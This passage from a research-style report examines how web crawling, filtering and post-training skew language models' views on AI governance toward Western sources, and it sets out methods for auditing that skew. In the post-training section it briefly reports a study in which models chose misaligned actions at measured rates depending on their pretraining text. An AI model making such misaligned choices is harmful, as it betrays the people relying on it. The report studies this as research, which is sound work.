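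Prompting a model in another language doesn't always help. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated attitudes to risk with those of real people in Nanjing and Hong Kong, and found that prompts in Chinese gave less accurate results than prompts in English. The study measured attitudes to risky choices in general, not to the risks of AI. The paper's explanation is that models trained mostly on English may miss some of the context in Chinese.

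Language also affects answers on contested political subjects. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), three models gave different balances of opinion on the war in Ukraine depending on the language of the question, and the differences resembled those in public opinion, United Nations votes and aid to Ukraine. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, and found that commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Neither result shows that the training text was responsible, but both would be expected if models pick up the balance of opinion in each language's text.

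For AI governance, a model's default assumptions may matter most when someone asks about rules. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts about subjects such as taxes, discrimination law and data governance, none of which named a country. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose developers have all since released newer ones. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American institutions in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese institutions in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

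Without such an instruction, most answers in English compared several countries or stayed general. The four American models assumed the United States 29% of the time and any other single country only about 1% of the time. A civil servant in Nairobi who asks in English how the law protects people from automated decisions may therefore get a general answer or one about American law, but probably not one about Kenyan law. Asking in another language would help only if the model's training data included enough about Kenyan law in that language.

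Wang and Suresh think one cause may be that English phrases such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies in web text. Other possible causes they list are human feedback, differences in translation and hidden instructions from the companies, and they couldn't separate these effects in their audit. If the first explanation is right, filters could strengthen the American default by removing English pages about other countries' institutions. But the default would probably exist without any filter, because the crawl contains so many American pages.

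### How models compare with public opinion

Anyone who calls a model's view of AI regulation too Western needs to know what people elsewhere think. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed preferences in seven countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. A model that had learned only British and German opinion would therefore correctly predict the preference in Brazil, India and South Africa on this question. If a model had learned about African views mainly from official documents on sovereignty, it might wrongly predict that South Africans prefer national rules.

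The survey also found differences within countries. People with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference than others for safety over innovation, and more strongly favoured giving authority to governments rather than technology companies. Such people write most strategies, articles and legal commentaries, so a model trained on a perfectly balanced mix of the world's governance writing could still misrepresent what people worldwide want.

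Public attitudes are also hard to reduce to being for or against AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents said they were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% said they were worried about the risks, so many must have said both. A chatbot that lists benefits and then risks could therefore be closer to British opinion than one that takes a side, though it might sound evasive. No known study has compared models' answers to questions about AI regulation with surveys from several countries. The World Values Survey results are the best available substitute, but they mostly concern religion, family, politics and trust.

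### Can post-training make up for the loss?

Post-training could in principle correct any of these defaults, and it did reduce the effect of pretraining in the experiments. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, which used about 2 million example conversations and then 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When then told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with extra examples of good behaviour.

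However, after post-training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, though it had been the worst of the four before. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a fault more easily if the training text included plenty of examples of it. This result makes it risky to predict a finished model's answers from its training text, even when the text has an obvious slant.

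The other experiments also found lasting effects. In the study of Chinese news, Llama 2 still gave more favourable answers after standard post-training in English. Pouget and colleagues trained their English-only image models further on worldwide data, but the models still recognised less of the world than those that had started with worldwide data. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English-only data matched or beat the English-only models on the standard Western tests, and did better on pictures from elsewhere. This suggests that a developer would do better to keep varied text in pretraining than to add it afterwards.

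All these models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and their post-training was simpler. Tice and colleagues didn't use the reinforcement learning that large companies now rely on, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on the resulting scores. Their safety examples were also mostly about misuse rather than the behaviour they tested. A company that deliberately trained its model to present views from several regions might well remove most of the bias. But reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already gives occasionally, so if a model never mentions communal rights over data, somebody would have to write examples that do.

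Post-training can also add a slant. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models, mostly from 2024, about 2,371 political figures. The models refused to answer only 3.3% of the time, but refusals and omissions tended to reflect the sensitivities of each company's home audience. A Chinese model could therefore leave out a Chinese critic of Chinese AI policy even if the critic's writing had passed every pretraining filter.

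The study counts a fact about someone as missing only if most of the other models mention it. If every model had lost the same argument because their developers used similar filters, the study would not detect the omission.

### Web search and better prompts

Filtering probably matters little when a chatbot can answer a question by looking up a known document, such as the African Union's strategy, because web search can find a PDF even if the training pipeline skipped it.

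Retrieved text can change a model's answers considerably. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb2. When they gave models a country's state media to read before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. This supports the idea that search can outweigh pretraining, but it also means search can replace one bias with another.

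The share of FineWeb's English state-media pages that came from state-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters, rose from 39% in the 2013 crawls to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest increase to independent publishers blocking crawlers. State media of both kinds made up only about 0.2% of English pages, and the "controlled" group includes Al Jazeera and Voice of America as well as Russian and Chinese outlets. Still, if publishers also block the crawlers that chatbots use to search, chatbots will find governments' accounts of their own AI policies more easily than independent reporting on them.

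In smaller languages, a few broadcasters can supply much of the available text. State media account for 17.8% of FineWeb2's pages in Uyghur and 7.0% in Hausa. Nearly all of that 7.0% comes from outlets classed as independent, probably including the Hausa services of European broadcasters such as the BBC. A search in Hausa for news about AI rules in Nigeria could therefore return a report edited in London.

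Search helps least with open questions. If a user asks for the main risks of AI, the model may not search at all, or may just look up "main risks of AI" in English. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which multilingual search systems favoured documents in the language of the question or in widely used languages. A model that doesn't associate dependence on foreign technology with AI risk is unlikely to search for African writing about it.

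Users can avoid this by naming a country or a viewpoint in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a Chinese person raised the average score for China from 0.81 to 0.84, as much as asking in Chinese did, and doing both raised it to 0.86. But Kazemi and colleagues used both methods in all their tests, and errors were still far more common in languages with little web text. Prompts work better when a model has learned more about a place.

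Rewording a question can also make factual answers more accurate. The four models in Hung's benchmark gave the right figure 23.5% of the time when he asked for it directly, and 31.7% when he asked how the country compared with its region. But fewer than 0.1% of their answers included an admission of not knowing. A user who asks about Kenya's AI laws will usually get a confident reply whether or not the model's training data covered them, and so has little reason to try a different prompt or check another source.

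## How to measure the skew

A small team could begin measuring the skew using the public code of an open pipeline such as FineWeb. The team could collect governance writing of known origin, run it through the filters and count how much from each origin gets through. Choosing the writing and working out what caused any difference would be harder.

### Building the reference set

The team first needs a collection of documents chosen regardless of whether a crawler found them. Policy databases are a convenient place to start. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of 1,260 AI policy instruments that records each one's source address, language, issuing authority, legal status and date. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws on AGORA, a Georgetown University database that labels AI governance documents with 78 content tags. *Strategic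 Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) compares countries using the OECD's repository of national strategies, which has standardised metadata.

Databases like these hold mostly official texts. In an audit of 1,233 of the 1,260 instruments, 1,695 of the 2,038 sources were official publications. Coverage of most countries is also thin. The 242-document collection used in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* has only one document for 45 of its 68 jurisdictions. A study built only on databases would mainly measure how filters treat official texts.

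The rest has to come from local repositories, such as SciELO for Latin American journals and African Journals Online, and from newspaper archives, parliamentary hearings, unions and campaign groups. The team should ask librarians and journalists in each country to list the outlets, then draw items at random from each one. A search engine finds pages that crawlers can reach, so using one to collect the documents would make the loss from crawling look too small. Faveri and Bhasin included strategies with titles such as "action plan" or "policy framework" and treated updated versions as separate documents. The team could likewise count each draft of a bill separately.

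Each document then needs separate labels for place, language, genre and viewpoint. Place needs several entries because the Nairobi policy institute's article might have a Kenyan author, publisher and subject but an American server. Its other labels might be "English", "policy brief" and "opposes copying foreign law".

A program can't reliably fill in the place labels from web addresses. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried this in *FineWeb-CLaR* on all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, and could assign a region to only 25.6% of them. Even the highest-confidence labels matched the region declared in the page's own code in only 41% of the cases they could check. For a reference set of a few thousand documents, people can look up each publisher instead.

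### Recording where each document is lost

Common Crawl publishes an index that shows how many of each site's addresses its crawler knew about and how many it fetched. If the index listed 300 known addresses for the Nairobi institute and 60 fetched pages, the crawler fetched 20% of the addresses it knew about. The index leaves out pages that the crawler never discovered, but the team can count those in the reference set, which lists pages known to exist.

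The team has to rerun the later stages itself. Ostendorff (2026) points out in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that developers typically publish datasets without the low-scoring pages. FineWeb2 is an exception because its developers also published the discarded pages. For other pipelines, the team can download the raw pages from Common Crawl and process them with the public code.

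An audit of the skew should run every filter on every page, including pages an earlier filter dropped, and log every rule that a page fails. For example, Penedo and colleagues require a FineWeb2 page to have at least 50 words and no more than 90% of its lines as bullet points. A page with 40 words, all in bullet points, fails both tests, so relaxing one of them wouldn't save it. If the log stopped at the first failure, a reader could wrongly conclude that relaxing that one rule would be enough.

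Developers can do this logging, and some already do part of it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, compares what its default and adapted filters removed from the same text. The default filters removed all of a collection of Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters). After the developers switched off three rules that made no sense for Arabizi, the filters removed 4.6% of it.

Every rate also needs a clear denominator. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the filters of Dolma 3, another open dataset, on web pages with comments, and reports that 28.8% survived the rules, 40.4% the language filters and 47.1% the quality filter. If each figure is a share of the pages that reached that stage, about 5.5% survived all three. If each filter ran on the full set, these figures don't give the overall survival rate.

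Deduplication is harder to rerun because it depends on every other page in the snapshot. The team can instead search the finished dataset for a distinctive sentence from each lost document. If the sentence appears on another site, the team should record that the page is gone but its text remains.

### Dividing the gap among the stages

For each stage, the team works out both groups' retention rates, counting only the pages that reach that stage, and then the retention ratio:

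retention ratio = non-Western retention rate / Western retention rate

Suppose that Western and non-Western authors each write 10,000 governance pages. The rates below are invented.

| Stage | Western pages kept | Non-Western pages kept | Retention ratio | Natural logarithm of ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.667 | −0.405 | 61% |
| Language identification | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.918 | −0.085 | 13% |
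| Rules | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.938 | −0.065 | 10% |
| Quality scoring | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.900 | −0.105 | 16% |
| All stages | 0.094 | 0.049 | 0.517 | −0.661 | 100% |

About 941 Western pages and 486 non-Western ones reach the training text, a ratio of about 0.52. Multiplying the four stage ratios gives the same result. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the gap divides exactly among the stages:

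log(overall ratio) = log(crawling ratio) + log(language ratio) + log(rules ratio) + log(quality ratio)

Crawling accounts for about 61% of the gap (−0.405 / −0.661), and the three filters together account for the other 39%. Auditors who started with crawled pages would find a ratio of 0.77 and miss the largest loss, which occurs during crawling. If they looked only at the finished dataset, they would find the whole gap but might attribute all of it to the filters.

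The method also works if the groups write different amounts. If non-Western authors wrote half as many pages as Western authors, the ratio of pages in the training text would fall to about 0.26. This difference would add another −0.693 to the sum and account for just over half of the new total.

A stage that favours non-Western pages has a positive logarithm, so its share is negative and another stage's share can exceed 100%. The shares also depend on the order of the stages. If the language detector and the rules would both drop the same bilingual page, the loss counts toward the share of whichever runs first. This is another reason to run every filter on every page.

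To measure the skew for a viewpoint, researchers should compare pages that express it with other governance pages from the same place. If a filter keeps 20% of Kenyan governance pages but 5% of those that object to foreign control of AI, the retention ratio for that objection is 0.25, regardless of how many Kenyan pages the filter keeps overall.

### How many pages it takes

In the worked case, the quality classifier kept 20% of Western pages and 18% of non-Western ones. A standard formula gives the number of pages needed in each group to detect such a difference:

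n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two retention rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false positive and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Western rate | Non-Western rate | Pages needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | About 6,000 |
| 20% | 15% | About 900 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |

Many countries don't have 6,000 governance pages. Al Ghussin and colleagues found only 546 documents in Chichewa linked to Malawi, across all subjects. The 6,000 pages also have to reach the quality classifier, and in the worked case only 27% of non-Western pages do, so the team would have to start with about 22,000. It could instead feed documents that the crawler missed straight into the classifier, but that would test only the classifier, not the whole pipeline.

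Pages from the same site make matters worse because they tend to score alike. Ostendorff found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in quality scores was between sites rather than within them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (pages per site − 1) × share of variation between sites

With ten pages from each site and a share of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, so the required sample rises from 6,000 pages to about 33,000. The correction may be smaller for a collection as specialised as governance writing. Taking one page per site, as Lucy and colleagues did, avoids the correction but requires 6,000 sites.

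A smaller study can still be worth doing if it reports its uncertainty. With 400 unrelated pages in each group and the same two rates, the estimated ratio is 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.20. This would rule out a very large skew but little else. Pooling countries narrows the interval, but good results for India could then hide a large loss in Indonesia. A multilevel model is a reasonable compromise because it estimates all the countries together and pulls the estimates with the least data towards the average.

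Testing many groups also raises the risk of false positives. If a team compares 20 countries on five filters and there are no real differences, about five of the 100 comparisons will still look significant at the 5% level. Stranisci and colleagues adjusted for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. A new study should use the same correction but also sample sentences that no filter flagged, which their audit by region left out.

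### Separating place from the kind of page

Retention may differ between countries because they publish different kinds of documents. Suppose a filter keeps 40% of journal articles and 10% of newspaper columns, wherever they come from. If the Western documents are 80% articles and 20% columns, and the non-Western documents are 20% articles and 80% columns, the filter will keep 34% of the Western documents and 16% of the non-Western ones, a retention ratio of 0.47.

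The simplest control is to compare pages of the same subject and genre and similar length, for example Kenyan and British newspaper columns of 600 to 1,000 words about data protection. When too few pages match on all three, a regression can estimate the effect of place while holding subject, genre and length constant.

Both ratios matter. The controlled ratio, 1 in this example, shows whether place itself makes a difference. The uncontrolled ratio, 0.47, shows how much non-Western writing is missing, which is what affects the model. If African critics of foreign AI companies publish mostly in newspapers because journals charge fees they can't pay, then controlling for genre removes part of the skew the study is meant to measure.

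Controlling for some page features would be a mistake. If a classifier marks pages down for unfamiliar names or for the way Nigerians write English, a regression that holds those features constant could show no effect of place even though the filter drops Nigerian pages because of them.

### Changing one thing at a time

Paired tests get closer to a cause. The team takes a real document, changes one feature, and runs both versions through the same filter.

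The easiest version of the test changes only place names. In the institute's article, Kenya becomes Britain, Nairobi becomes London and the Kenyan data commissioner becomes the British one. The team should also make the opposite change to British articles, in case the editing itself affects the score. It also helps to include obscure Western places. If changing London to Rotherham hurts an article's score as much as changing it to Nairobi, the classifier is probably reacting to unfamiliar names in general. The team should leave out articles that make little sense after the swap, such as one that would now describe Swahili speakers in Rotherham.

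Paired tests need far fewer pages, since each page serves as its own control. Suppose that when the names are changed to Kenyan ones, 3% of all pages switch from kept to dropped and 1% switch from dropped to kept. The net loss is two percentage points, the same as the gap between 20% and 18%, but detecting it takes about 780 pairs instead of 6,000 pages per group. However, the test measures only the effect of the names, not how Kenyan and British writing differ in practice.

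To test the effect of style, the team can reword a document and keep its content, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did when they rewrote text in Wikipedia's style. For governance writing, it would also be worth doing the reverse, such as rewriting a ministry's statement as first-person testimony. Someone has to check that both versions state the same facts and argue with the same force.

Language is the hardest feature to isolate. Translators tend to smooth out odd phrasing, shorten or lengthen sentences and replace local idioms with standard ones. If an essay scores higher in English than in Swahili, the difference may come from the language or from the translator's tidier prose. *FanarGuard* (2025), a study of an Arabic safety filter, had three people check more than 200 translated questions and answers. Translation had made the text less poetic but hadn't changed whether it was culturally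 acceptable. That stylistic change could still affect a quality classifier's scores, even if it may not matter for a safety filter.

One check is to translate an English article into Swahili and back, then compare the filter's scores for the two English versions. In principle both make the same argument, so any change in score comes from translation. Another check is to compare scores for laws that governments officially issue in two languages, since professionals prepared both versions.

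Raw scores in different languages aren't comparable either. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that scores shift for languages the classifier wasn't trained on. Ostendorff found that the DCLM classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while one of Nvidia's classifiers scored English sites higher. So a Swahili article that scores higher than its English translation might still rank near the bottom of all Swahili pages. The team should compare each version's rank among pages in its own language.

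### Who decides what a page argues

A program can count countries, but a person has to read a document to know whether it argues that foreign companies threaten a nation's sovereignty. The team needs a codebook that defines each position, with examples and borderline cases. The categories should come from reading the documents, including those from outside the West. A list drawn from Western policy debates might have five categories of safety risk and only one, "other," for Ubuntu, communal data rights and reparations.

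Annotators should come from the regions concerned and read the documents in the original language. An outsider might code a Brazilian column as anti-regulation when Brazilian readers would recognise it as an attack on one party's bill. Two people from the same country can also disagree, especially if one works for a ministry and the other for a union, so each document should have at least two annotators, preferably from different backgrounds. Annotators shouldn't know which documents the filters kept. They should be able to give a page several labels and mark whose view each passage expresses, which would help with texts like the German charity's report on Kenyan data workers.

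Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, two students agreed on 85% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.46. This implies that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because both voted to keep most sentences. Raw agreement is also misleading for rare viewpoints. If 2% of pages mention communal data rights, two annotators who never used the label would agree 100% of the time but miss every page that mentions them.

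Agreement between coders could be poor. Al Ghussin and colleagues asked two people to match 100 topics from web text to 14 cultural categories, and kappa was only 0.25. A language model that helped to assign the categories matched the people's agreed answer only 22% of the time. Positions on AI law may be easier to recognise than categories such as "context" and "communicative goals", but a team should still test a model against human coders before using it to code documents.

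Labelling mistakes tend to make losses look smaller than they are. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of pages that make the sovereignty argument and 20% of the others. If a fifth of the pages labelled "sovereignty" don't really make the argument, the measured rate for that label will be 12%, and the ratio of the two rates will look like 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Coding is also slow. If two annotators each spent ten minutes per document, 6,000 documents would take 2,000 hours of work. It makes sense to run the filters first, then code a random sample of the kept and dropped documents from each place.

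### Training with the filter on and off

To learn whether the losses change a model's answers, a team has to train models that differ only in the filter. The experiment by Tice and colleagues on writing about AI is a good template because they kept the amount of text and the post-training the same with and without the filter. They also asked each question in eight formats.

Switching off a quality classifier changes much more than governance writing, because it also lets in a great deal of junk. If the model's answers about AI law changed, the junk might be responsible. A cleaner design would use four models:

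| Model | Training text |
|---|---|
| 1 | All filters on |
| 2 | Quality classifier off |
| 3 | All filters on, with dropped non-Western governance pages put back |
| 4 | All filters on, with the same amount of dropped Western governance pages put back |

Comparing the first two models shows the effect of the classifier as a whole. Comparing the third with the fourth shows whether it matters where the restored pages came from. The team should train each model several times with different random seeds to tell a small effect from luck. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with filtered and unfiltered French text. In one comparison, the average score on six general tests was 60.3 without the filter and 61.2 with it, while the standard errors on the individual tests ranged from about 0.5 to 1.4 points. A change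 in how often a model mentions sovereignty could be just as hard to detect.

The small amount of text is a more serious obstacle. Ten thousand restored pages of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.002% of a 500-billion-token collection, about one five-hundredth of the share that Tice and colleagues added, so a null result wouldn't be surprising. The team could repeat the restored pages ten times in one model and 100 times in another to see how much text is needed to change the answers. If the answers don't change even with 100 repetitions, ordinary filtering of those pages probably doesn't matter much for the questions asked.

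Each of the runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so training four models three times each would take 240,000 hours. They found that adding their documents only in the last 10% of training produced most of the benefit. A team could therefore start all its models from one shared checkpoint and vary only the last 10%, using perhaps a tenth of the computing time. This would probably exaggerate the effect of the restored pages, because the models would be trained on them last.

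The questions should include some that name no country, such as "What are the main risks of AI?", and some that ask directly for an African or Brazilian position. Annotators who don't know which model wrote an answer can code it with the same codebook used for the documents. If small models write too poorly for this, the team can instead measure how much probability each model gives to different endings of a sentence such as "The greatest danger of foreign AI systems is".

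Estimating each page's influence on a finished model takes less compute than retraining, but the estimates aren't reliable enough to replace it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

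### Searching the training text

Researchers can use search tools for open training text to count the pages that contain "data colonialism" or to check whether a sentence from a lost article survives elsewhere. These tools sort every position in the text alphabetically in advance, so they can find a phrase without reading trillions of words. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version that has a public web interface and an index 7% of the usual size.

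Exact search misses any page that makes the argument in other words. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) addresses this by asking a language model for related terms and searching for combinations of them. On 301 test questions, the original key terms could reach 70% of the relevant documents on average, and the best model's expanded list could reach 85%. For the hardest tenth of questions, the expanded list reached only 45%. Rare arguments in unfamiliar vocabulary seem likely to be among these hard cases. A model that learned little about African debates also may not suggest the terms that Africans use, so annotators from the region should write the search terms, or at least add to them.

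Other tools start from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches an answer from OLMo, an open model, against all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data and shows documents that contain the same wording, usually within five seconds. If OLMo describes AI sovereignty in a phrase from a Washington think tank, the tool might find the source. But its creators warn that a match doesn't show the document caused the answer. The match may not even be relevant. When Ruckdeschel and colleagues traced an answer about trauma among people who help trauma victims, the phrase "similar symptoms such as anxiety" matched a document on nicotine and caffeine.

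These tools search text that survived filtering, so the team still has to check any low count against the raw crawl.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Outsiders can't rerun the pipeline for closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can rebuild a filter from its published description, but the copy may differ from the original. *Data Caricatures* (2025) rebuilt the quality filter for Google's PaLM model but had to replace an unavailable book collection with Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old. Any conclusion about African writing drawn from this copy would depend partly on how much that writing resembles old books.

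The training-data summaries required by disclosure laws can't fill this gap, because a list of sources doesn't show how many Kenyan pages a developer collected and then discarded. EU law requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required information as a "common minimal baseline". California also requires summaries, but not a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). xAI is challenging the California law, and an appeals court had not published a decision by late November 2026. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries leave critical parts of dataset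 production hidden.

Site owners can check their server logs for visits from AI companies' crawlers. If the Nairobi institute's logs show that OpenAI's crawler has never visited, OpenAI probably didn't collect the site directly, though it could still have obtained the pages through Common Crawl or a licence. If the crawler fetched 200 pages, the institute knows that OpenAI received them but not what it did with them.

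Anyone can also test a closed model by comparing what it mentions unprompted with what it can explain on request. If it never lists dependence on foreign technology among AI's risks but describes the African Union's concerns accurately when asked, enough text remained in the training data for it to learn the argument, and the problem is what it mentions by default. If it does badly on both, the text may have been missing or rare. Neither result is enough to tell whether the crawl, the filters, the mixing weights or post-training was responsible.

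Comparing models on identical questions removes some distortions. Hung's 10% margin makes it hard to compare regions fairly, but it was the same for every model, so differences between models in the size of the regional gap are more informative. Models from Chinese developers gave wrong figures 12 points less often for the Global South than for the Global North. The gap was 10 points for Western developers' models, and the difference between the two groups of models could easily be due to chance.

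The most informative test would need a developer's help. An outside auditor could give the developer the reference set and ask it to run the documents through its pipeline. The developer would report only how many documents from each group passed each stage, so it wouldn't have to reveal its training text or filters. It might be tempted to adjust the pipeline to do well on those documents, so the auditor should publish only part of the set and keep the rest for later tests.
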